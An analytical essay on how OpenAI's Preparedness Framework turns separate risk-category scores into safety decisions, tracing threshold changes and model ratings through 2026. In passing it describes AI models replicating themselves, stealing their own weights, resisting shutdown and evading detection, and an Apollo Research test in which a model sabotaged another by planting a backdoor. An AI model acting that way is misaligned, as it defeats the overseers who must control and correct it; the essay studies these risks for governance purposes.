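# When one risk category is enough: rules for combining AI risk categories into safety decisions

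## The rule that any one category can trigger commitments

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding if a model turns out to be dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By December 2025, twelve developers had published such a policy, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds. In these, the developer describes an ability that would be dangerous without extra protection, tests for it, and promises stronger security, limits on release or a halt if a model has it.

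These abilities are as different as helping someone produce a pathogen, breaking into a well-defended computer network, and doing AI research without human help. Developers need different experts and tests for each, so they score each one separately. They then need a rule for turning the scores into a single decision about whether to release the model, hold it back, or stop developing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, lets a rise in any single risk category trigger the company's safety commitments. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories instead of four. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document again, and much of it still dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still rates models by category. On 5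 November 2026 it released a hacking model to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported.

### The basic terms

A *risk category* is a domain of possible severe harm that the developer scores separately. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human direction. All four concern catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or of death or severe harm to many people.

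A *level* is a step on a category's scale. OpenAI used four: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model at Low helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation. At Medium it makes skilled operators much faster at the central tasks of an attack, for example by halving the time they need. A model at High can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against hardened targets with no human involved, or can carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. A model at Critical can carry out a whole operation given only a goal, or can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in any software project.

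A *threshold* is the point at which a category moves up to a level that carries duties. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them. A *trigger* is a condition that obliges the developer to act once a model meets it. Aleksander Madry, who then led OpenAI's preparedness work, used the word in this sense in a statement to the US Senate, promising thresholds "that trigger changes to our security, development, and deployment processes".

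Every category gets two scores. *Pre-mitigation risk* is the risk before the developer applies safeguards, and *post-mitigation risk* is the risk that remains afterwards. For the first score, OpenAI committed to testing the most dangerous version of a model it knew how to make. Testers would write prompts tailored to the risk and fine-tune the model (train it further on narrow material) for the particular misuse. They would repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model, had more than doubled. For the second score, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A sample scorecard in the document, with invented results, rates persuasion Medium before mitigation and Low after it.

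The scorecard has two columns, so a usable rule must state which column it applies to and how many categories must cross the threshold.

### Why one category is enough

OpenAI's commitments apply as soon as any tracked category rises in severity, "rather than only when they all increase together". The company chose this rule to err on the side of safety, because improvements in capabilities across domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate".

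Suppose a developer trains three models in succession. The first reaches High in cybersecurity and stays at Low elsewhere. The second also reaches High in CBRN, with the other two categories at Medium. Only the third reaches High in all four. Under the any-one rule, the developer has duties from the first model onwards. Under an all-together rule, it could release two models with serious hacking ability before it had any duties. If all four categories reached High together, both rules would take effect at the same time, so the any-one rule can never take effect later than the all-together rule. OpenAI gave no evidence in the document that the categories rise unevenly, but it did not need strong evidence of this to justify the choice on safety grounds.

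A drawback of this rule is that one mistaken High score is enough to hold up a release. OpenAI did not discuss such false alarms, though it hoped to keep the disruption from any one trigger small.

The any-one sentence sits inside a longer passage on why OpenAI grouped risks into categories at all, and that passage opens with fine-tuning. Specialised training or prompting may bring out far more of a model's ability in one domain than general testing would. A team that wants to know the worst case in cybersecurity has to build a cybersecurity version of the model and test that, and the result is a score for one category. The passage then adds two practical reasons for separate categories:

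- Specialists can design the tests and the monitoring for their own field. In the document's specimen tests, for instance, biologists with doctorates try to write instructions for developing a biological agent, with and without the model's help, while security professionals look for faults in misconfigured web servers.
- Safeguards can fit the danger. If only one category is high, the developer can treat that one and has less need of what OpenAI called "broader, more disruptive actions".

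This last point makes the any-one rule easier for a company to follow. An easily triggered rule would be hard to keep if the company had to stop all work each time, but less so if a High score in persuasion, for example, led to safeguards against persuasion.

OpenAI also conceded that the categories may not be independent and are likely to interact, and that it had drawn the lines between them partly for operational convenience. It described the four as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. The any-one rule can only act on dangers that have a row on the scorecard. Because the list was almost certainly incomplete, OpenAI added a fifth row for "unknown unknowns" and a standing process for finding new categories.

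### The three baselines

Three commitments that OpenAI called safety baselines set out what OpenAI must do after a trigger, which the any-one sentence does not specify. Each commitment repeats the any-one condition with different wording.

| Baseline | Condition, met in any one category | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Asset protection | High before mitigation, reached or forecast | Harden security against theft of the model by the time it reaches High |
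| Restricting deployment | High before mitigation, reached or forecast | Hold back deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium or below |
| Restricting development | Critical before mitigation, reached or forecast | Develop the model further only if safeguards bring the risk down to High or below |

Security requirements depend only on the pre-mitigation score, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can get around the refusals and filters its developer added. OpenAI's list of possible security measures includes limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments.

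Deployment, by contrast, depends on the score after mitigation. A model that scored High in every category before mitigation could still be deployed if OpenAI judged that its safeguards had lowered each score to Medium. The document also allows OpenAI to count restricting deployment to trusted parties as a safeguard, so a score can fall even though the model itself has not changed. Anyone checking whether OpenAI kept this baseline would therefore need to see the evidence behind the post-mitigation score.

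The development baseline has an exception for work that makes the model safer. To protect against Critical risk, OpenAI also said it needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Protection against outside misuse could not meet this requirement, which concerns the model's own conduct.

The sentence about any one category is broader than the commitments in the three baselines. It covers any increase in a category's severity, including a move from Low to Medium, but none of the baselines applies at Medium. Under the baselines, one category is enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments only if it reaches High or Critical, or looks likely to.

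### A worked case: "High" in persuasion

The document ends with two hypothetical scenarios. In the first, a model that OpenAI has just trained scores High in persuasion. Under the framework's definition, this means its content is about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.

1. The Preparedness team, which does the testing, raises the pre-mitigation score for persuasion to High in its monthly report and attaches its evidence.
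2. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, accepts the evidence. Two baselines now apply. OpenAI may not go on to deploy the model until safeguards bring persuasion down to Medium, and it must secure the model against theft by the actors most likely to want it, here probably foreign disinformation groups.
3. The Preparedness team consults the relevant teams and proposes a set of safeguards. The advisory group agrees, and its chair passes the case to OpenAI's leadership, with copies of the documents to the board.
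4. The leadership accepts both the High rating and the plan. The board could overrule it and does not.
5. The Preparedness team keeps testing both versions of the model. Persuasion stays at High without safeguards and at Medium with them. An outside audit confirms this, if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor, and the model goes out.

The cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy ratings don't affect any step of this case, and the result would be the same if all three were Low. The development baseline doesn't apply either, because High is below Critical.

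People make the decision at every stage, so a test result triggers nothing until someone accepts it. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision unless the board reverses it. The leadership may also act without the advisory group, which OpenAI said has no power to "filibuster". The testing team was small for its responsibilities. It had four members at launch, including Madry, who expected it to grow to 15 to 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*.

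The second scenario applies the development baseline to a forecast. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and now projects that cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. It asks for a fast-track review. Once the advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast, OpenAI may not continue training that model until it has safeguards that will keep cybersecurity at High or below. A forecast in one category is therefore enough to stop a training run, even though no model has yet shown the ability.

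### The first scorecard: GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. At the time, it said only that the model scored no higher than Medium in any category. That statement covers every category, as the any-one rule requires, but it did not show outsiders which categories were rated Medium or why. OpenAI published the separate scores on 8 August 2024 in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's testing.

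| Category | Selected results | Level before mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With ten attempts per task, solved 19% of high-school, 0% of collegiate and 1% of professional hacking-competition tasks | Low |
| Biological threats | 69% on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | Low |
| Persuasion | Text more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 cases; voice no more persuasive than a human | Medium, marginally |
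| Model autonomy | No success in 100 trials of autonomous replication tasks | Low |

The card gives an overall rating of Medium and states that the highest-rated category determines it. This is equivalent to the any-one rule, because the maximum of the four ratings reaches High exactly when at least one category does. The 2023 document contains no such formula, but when the framework came out, Cyber Daily described its final score as the highest score of any category.

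GPT-4o's text results barely met the thresholds for Medium that OpenAI had fixed in advance. Its articles and chatbot conversations were more persuasive than human-written articles in three of twelve comparisons, but not in aggregate. OpenAI rated the voice version Low, as its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The company thus used the higher result within the category as well as across categories, so the text results in one category set the rating for the whole model. If OpenAI had counted Low as 1 and Medium as 2 and averaged the category ratings, GPT-4o would have scored 1.25, much closer to Low.

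The Medium rating changed nothing in practice, because Medium was already within the limit for deployment and no baseline applied. A commentary on the forum site GreaterWrong, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, complained that the framework's Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that its High thresholds were alarmingly high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, had also found the danger levels high, citing the Critical definition for cybersecurity. The complaint about Medium thresholds is correct for the three baselines. The complaint about High thresholds matters for the rule itself, because a rule that needs only one category gives little protection if every category has a very high threshold. The release of GPT-4o is evidence that OpenAI computed the overall rating as promised, but it did not test whether the company would hold a model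 back.

The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that o1, a later OpenAI model, was rated Medium in two categories, persuasion and CBRN, and Low in the other two. Under the highest-category rule, o1's overall rating is Medium, the same as GPT-4o's. Because the overall rating doesn't reflect how many categories reached that level, a reader who saw nothing else would have missed that the model could now help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat.

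## Choosing the risk categories and their levels

If persuasion had not been one of the four categories, GPT-4o would have been rated Low overall on the same test results. An any-one rule protects only against the dangers the company chooses to list.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, removed persuasion from its risk categories and moved nuclear and radiological risk out of those that can trigger commitments. It also split up model autonomy and dropped the two lower risk levels. A single category can still trigger commitments, because each threshold carries its own duties regardless of the other categories. But fewer abilities can now cross a threshold.

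### Five criteria for joining the list

Version 2 has two lists. *Tracked categories* have thresholds with duties attached, and OpenAI tests for them before each major release. *Research categories* are areas that could cause or contribute to severe harm but have no thresholds yet. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it drew partly from Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
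2. **Measurable:** OpenAI has tests, or could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it has begun.

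A danger must meet all five criteria to join the list, which is an all-together test, but the list then works by the any-one rule. Suppose reviewers have an 80% chance of passing a real danger on each criterion, and their five judgments are independent. The danger then has a 0.8⁵ chance of joining the list, or about one in three. Real judgments would not be independent, and OpenAI reviews the list periodically, but every added criterion still makes the list shorter.

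Unlike the other four criteria, the second describes the state of testing, so a danger can fail it and still be as severe as any on the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi wanted OpenAI to track such dangers anyway, using qualitative judgment, and to treat a suspected High as High. That would cover the dangers this criterion leaves out, but it would also delay some releases on suspicion alone.

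OpenAI also dropped the row for "unknown unknowns". Thezvi objected that adding a category once a danger becomes known defeats the purpose of the row. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on GreaterWrong, welcomed the change, saying that the row had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. The second view is more convincing on triggers, because a row without a definition or a test gives nobody a reason to raise its score. The useful part of the old arrangement was the standing search for new categories.

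The list may soon change again. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules and has said that outside organisations will take part, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What could trigger action before and after

| Area | Under the 2023 version | Under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | High or Critical persuasive ability | Nothing |
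| Nuclear and radiological | High or Critical, as part of CBRN | No fixed level; OpenAI may strengthen safeguards after consulting the US government |
| Model autonomy | High: open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase. Critical: replication in the wild, escape with its own weights, or fully autonomous AI research | High or Critical in AI self-improvement only |
| Low and Medium | No baseline applied, but Medium was the highest risk allowed at deployment after safeguards | No level below High; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

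Some thresholds also changed within categories that stayed on the list. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel biological threat. Under version 2, a model is rated High if it helps novices make known threats, and Critical if it helps experts develop a novel threat that is "highly dangerous". A model that could help experts develop a less dangerous novel agent, but could not help novices, therefore no longer meets either threshold.

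In cybersecurity, the wording changed in the opposite direction. Critical used to require working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", and it now requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model at Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also Critical, yet Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that no model in outside testing had broken into a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. A model with that record meets "many" far more easily than "all". It might also have been Critical under the old text, because OpenAI did not change the alternative condition, which is running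 a novel attack from only a high-level goal.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as state laws on labelling AI-made content. It added that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they fail. Thezvi could find only one technical ground for excluding them, the fifth criterion. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher made an argument that fits the second criterion. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack, so it is reasonable to deal with it through terms of service.

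OpenAI did roughly that. It restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its products, investigates misuse, and relies on its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must withhold a model, so a High score in persuasion, like the one in the 2023 document's example, would no longer hold up a deployment.

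Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting risks just as their models approach them. The scorecards partly support her concern, since GPT-4o and o1 had both reached Medium in persuasion, though neither was rated High.

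Thezvi objects that strong persuasion may be impossible to undo because the people it has worked on no longer want to undo it. A model at the old Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and presumably could also convince its users that it was not Critical. If that is right, persuasion at the top of the scale meets OpenAI's criterion of being irremediable, even though ordinary propaganda does not. The GreaterWrong analysis accepted the removal but still raised a milder concern about manipulation and deception.

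OpenAI's argument about society is a stronger reason to choose different remedies for very persuasive models than to give up the threshold. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, but it now has no obligation to act on what it finds.

A related category has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but it sets tiers only for the other three, so manipulation still has no threshold to cross. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

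### Moving a risk to research

OpenAI's case for moving nuclear risk is that it is hard to measure. Building a working weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI said nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Thezvi, who opposed most of the other removals, accepted this one because he considers biology by far the largest of the four CBRN threats. Although few harms are more severe than a nuclear attack, the category lost its thresholds under the second criterion because OpenAI could not test for it properly.

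OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. It tracks the first, AI self-improvement, because it considers a hard-to-notice acceleration in AI research a distinct danger with its own tests. The other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation, became research categories because OpenAI judged their threat models immature. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Whether long-range autonomy should be an added condition on the tracked categories is a separate dispute.

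Under the 2023 text, a model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild was Critical, which triggered the development baseline. Version 2 suggests responding to that ability by making it a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to amend its policy before the policy could restrain the model. Thezvi called the threat mature enough already, citing results that same week from a new benchmark, RepliBench, as a sign that models were close to replicating on their own. He also noted that the cybersecurity category still covers part of what was lost, a model's ability to steal its own weights.

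The threshold for the Critical level of self-improvement also rose. Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to halve the computing power needed for a result, used to be enough. The new text requires either a superhuman research agent or, as a lagging indicator, a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. At that pace, about three generations would pass in three months, before anyone could confirm that the model had met the second condition.

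### Dropping Low and Medium

OpenAI removed the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is nearly true, although the deployment baseline did use Medium as its ceiling. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk instead. The GreaterWrong analysis criticizes this standard for specifying nothing, since it would be right for any dangerous capability. The same analysis supports dropping the old post-mitigation tests, because a safeguard can pass such a test and still fail against a determined user.

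Outsiders could also use the lower levels to judge how close a model was to a trigger. Thezvi used them to make his own ratings of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, giving it about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.7 for CBRN on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). Under version 2, o1 and GPT-4o would both be below High in every tracked category, so the ratings would no longer show the difference between them in biology. A company can avoid this by publishing test scores along with the level. If it publishes only the level, the public gets no warning until a model reaches the trigger.

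### Splitting and merging categories

Splitting a risk category adds triggers if each part gets a threshold. Autonomy was split into three categories, but only one of them, self-improvement, has thresholds, so there are now fewer ways to trigger a commitment than before the split.

Splitting a risk category works as intended when a model can be rated at different levels in the resulting parts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra and the lighter Sol, still follows the three tracked categories of version 2. According to the ratings quoted in Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reaches High in self-improvement, the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Infobae reported that before expanding Astra's internal use, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research environments and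 built a central system that can stop a model's tasks. Under a single category for all dangerous capabilities, the models would both have been rated Critical, and the rating would not have shown their difference in self-improvement.

Each extra category also adds another chance of a false alarm and another set of tests to maintain, which are the usual reasons for merging categories.

A merged category can hide a rise in one of its abilities, depending on how it combines their scores. Suppose two abilities are each scored from 1 to 4, the threshold is 3, and a model scores 3 on one and 1 on the other. The category triggers if it takes the higher score, but not if it takes the average, 2, or requires both abilities to reach 3. In the last two cases, the developer is using an aggregate score or an all-together rule within the category, even if it has promised an any-one rule between categories.

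OpenAI's documents contain two examples of the problem. Biology and chemistry form one tracked category, and OpenAI said it would prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole category. A model that improved sharply in chemistry alone might show no rise on those tests.

The other example is "loss of control" in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which combines autonomy, deception and self-improvement. Its Tier 2 describes a model that works about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. Tier 1 covers models short of expert level, so a model with expert skill that was easy to monitor would fit neither tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it could close this gap by writing "OR" between the two conditions, as it did for Tier 3 of its cyber category. Anyone who merges categories should do the same, and should test each part separately.

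### Making "High" mean the same in every category

Taking the highest rating across categories makes sense only if a given level represents a similar danger in each of them. If High in biology began at a hundredth of the danger of High in cybersecurity, biology would usually reach High first. The company would look strict about biology only because it had set the lowest danger threshold there.

Version 2 defines the levels in the same words for every category, but not by a common quantity. High means a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means a meaningful risk of a new route without precedent. According to the GreaterWrong analysis, it is unclear whether High in biology means enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. The analysis also calls High in cybersecurity vague and warns that models might give human attackers an enormous boost before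 the models "automate" anything. By contrast, it suggests that High in self-improvement is low enough that models below that level are not frightening.

OpenAI's reuse of its thresholds is another sign that it did not calculate them from a fixed amount of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet its Tier 2 in biology and cybersecurity repeats the High thresholds of version 2 almost word for word. The thresholds may be low enough to serve either definition, but OpenAI has not shown that.

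A drafter can check comparability in four steps:

1. Fix one definition of harm for all categories, including an exchange rate between deaths and money, and state whether many small losses add up.
2. Write the threat model for each threshold: who acts, how often they try, and how much a model just at the threshold raises their success.
3. Estimate the affected population and the loss per successful event.
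4. Multiply, and compare the categories. If they differ by more than about a factor of ten, move a threshold or record the reason for the difference. The inputs are too uncertain for smaller gaps to mean much.

Here is the check for the High level in two categories, with invented numbers. One unit of severe harm is 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, and small losses count toward the total.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
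|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Novices try to make and release a known agent | Criminal groups automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies |
| Extra successes per year | 10 attempts × 1 percentage point = 0.1 | 50 groups × 200 attacks = 10,000 |
| Loss per success | 20,000 people exposed × 10% = 2,000 deaths | $2 million |
| Added harm per year | 200 deaths | $20 billion |
| Units of severe harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |

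On these assumptions, the two thresholds match. But the definition of High in biology doesn't say what percentage of the novices who try will succeed because of the model, and that percentage matters more than anything the definition does include. If it is 0.01%, the added harm falls to 0.001 units, and High in cybersecurity is a hundred times worse. If it is 100%, the added harm is 10 units, and High in biology is a hundred times worse.

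The first step can also change the answer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts only losses from a single incident, while version 2 does not specify whether losses must come from one incident. Under the single-incident definition, none of the 10,000 attacks in the example would count. A High level in cybersecurity would then have to be based on the chance of one enormous attack, which needs a separate threat model.

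For self-improvement, the calculation has no obvious starting point. OpenAI describes High in this category as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. High therefore marks lead time, with no estimate of harm, and a scorecard that lists both self-improvement and biology as High should include a note explaining this.

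## Checking whether capabilities rise together or separately

OpenAI recalled in August 2026 that its models were well short of dangerous levels in every category when it wrote the any-one rule in December 2023. At the time, it could only guess that the categories would rise at different rates. Its models have since reached High in all three tracked categories, so anyone can now compare the dates they reached it in each.

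### When each category crossed

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity that September but stayed below High in self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first High rating in self-improvement came in November, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

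| Release | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Below High | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High | Below High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

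The GPT-5.6 models, which came out between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, had the same ratings as GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI.

With the threshold at High, an any-one rule would have been triggered in July 2025 and an all-together rule on 17 November 2026, sixteen months later. By then, OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity had been out for 285 days and its first rated Critical for 75. GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical in cybersecurity but would not have triggered the all-together rule even then, because it is below High in self-improvement. With the threshold at Critical, the all-together rule would still not have been triggered, since only cybersecurity has reached that level. Under the four categories of 2023, the all-together rule could not have been triggered after April 2025, when OpenAI stopped rating persuasion.

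These dates record OpenAI's decisions, which it made with different standards of proof. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. Its High rating for biology is also partly a precaution, and it conceded that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion. Without a High biology rating for any model, the any-one rule would first have fired in February 2026, and the all-together rule would never have fired.

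A difference in standards could also lengthen the gaps between the dates. The only direct measure of this effect comes from Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical, and on 1 September that the model met the threshold, so moving from one standard to the other took weeks. Unless the other categories are very different, the difference in standards cannot explain a gap of sixteen months.

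The self-improvement date has another weakness. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model at High, so an internal model could have reached that level earlier. If so, the gap would be shorter for a rule that applies to internal use.

### One release in detail: GPT-5.3-Codex

Ratings change in large steps, so test scores show more clearly whether capabilities rise together. GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful case because OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in all three categories. Irregular, a security lab, ran additional hacking tests.

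| Category | Test | Change from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cyber range: complete attacks on an emulated network | 53% to 80% |
| Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench: known kinds of flaw in web applications | 87% to 90% |
| Cybersecurity | Professional hacking-competition tasks | Level |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% to 86% |
| Cybersecurity | Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% to 72% |
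| Cybersecurity | Irregular: evading detection | 52% to 53% |
| Biology | Tacit laboratory knowledge | About level |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | GPT-5.2-Codex still ahead |
| Biology | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | About level |
| Self-improvement | Reproducing changes to OpenAI's own code | About level |
| Self-improvement | Diagnosing past research problems at OpenAI | Slightly down |

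The cyber range has 15 scenarios. In each one, the model has to plan an attack, find weaknesses and chain them to reach a goal. It passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve, so the increase from 53% to 80% is a rise of four scenarios.

With so few scenarios, the rise is less certain than it looks from the percentages. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that its predecessor had failed, and failed one that its predecessor had passed. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 22% of the time. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had also passed two of the five. It scored 60%, which was OpenAI's previous best, so GPT-5.3-Codex raised that best by 20 percentage points.

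Two details make it more likely that the improvement is real. First, OpenAI had fixed an unintended weakness in the scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex failed, so the two models may not have faced the same task. Without that scenario, there are five gains and no losses. A five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance 6% of the time. Second, another scenario required the model to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without being given the exact memory addresses to attack, which earlier models had needed.

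Progress was also uneven within cybersecurity. On hacking-competition tasks, OpenAI's models went from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.3-Codex then did no better on the professional tasks but improved at long attacks with many steps. A developer who tested only competition tasks would have seen no change with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI decided to treat as High.

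The flat scores in self-improvement may also depend on the choice of test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model by training it on harmful material, for instance to give it a hidden backdoor. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human machine-learning practitioners. The exercise takes practical skill in training models, which is close to what the self-improvement category is meant to cover. But the tasks were short and set in a simple simulation, so the results are weaker evidence about the long research projects that OpenAI's threshold concerns.

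### The same pattern with GPT-6 Astra

The changes from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra are larger, and the tests have more tasks. OpenAI used the biology tests below to look for Critical ability and set a provisional threshold for each test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Bar for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: breaking into real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | None given |
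| Cybersecurity: working out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% | None given |
| Cybersecurity: attacking software like OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | None given |
| Biology: predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Biology: predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Biology: predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.75 |

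The ranges cover two versions of Astra, one of which OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. Astra scored about the same as Sol on the first and third biology tests. It did somewhat better on the second but remained far below the bar. In cybersecurity, it solved two and a half times as many of the real-world challenges as Sol did.

Self-improvement rose along with cybersecurity this time. Astra found the cause of 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, clearly more than Sol but still below OpenAI's bar for High. It also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model.

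Cybersecurity led at the first two releases, but self-improvement led at the third, GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi called its gain on the small language model "a huge jump", while Irregular found no improvement in hacking over GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI found little improvement in biology. Because the leading category changed, this record does not support putting the duties on one category and ignoring the rest.

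### Why the scores might diverge

One likely cause is training on tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good scores on the tasks a model attempts. This is easiest when scoring is automatic. A computer can check whether an attacker retrieved the hidden string in a hacking exercise, or whether a program passes its tests. Testing whether a laboratory procedure works takes people, materials and days.

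Results within biology fit this explanation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, which is largely programming. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, with 65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol. These results don't isolate the effect of training, since the models may differ in many other ways. Checkable tasks also cannot explain the order of the ratings, because self-improvement was the last category to reach High even though speeding up a program is as easy to score as breaking into one.

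Biology also has physical bottlenecks. OpenAI's working assumption is that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the troubleshooting that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A model can give advice about laboratory work but can't do it. At the Critical level, OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as the obstacles, and progress there depends on experimental data. To test one design skill, OpenAI needed unpublished measurements of 411 mutations in a single human protein.

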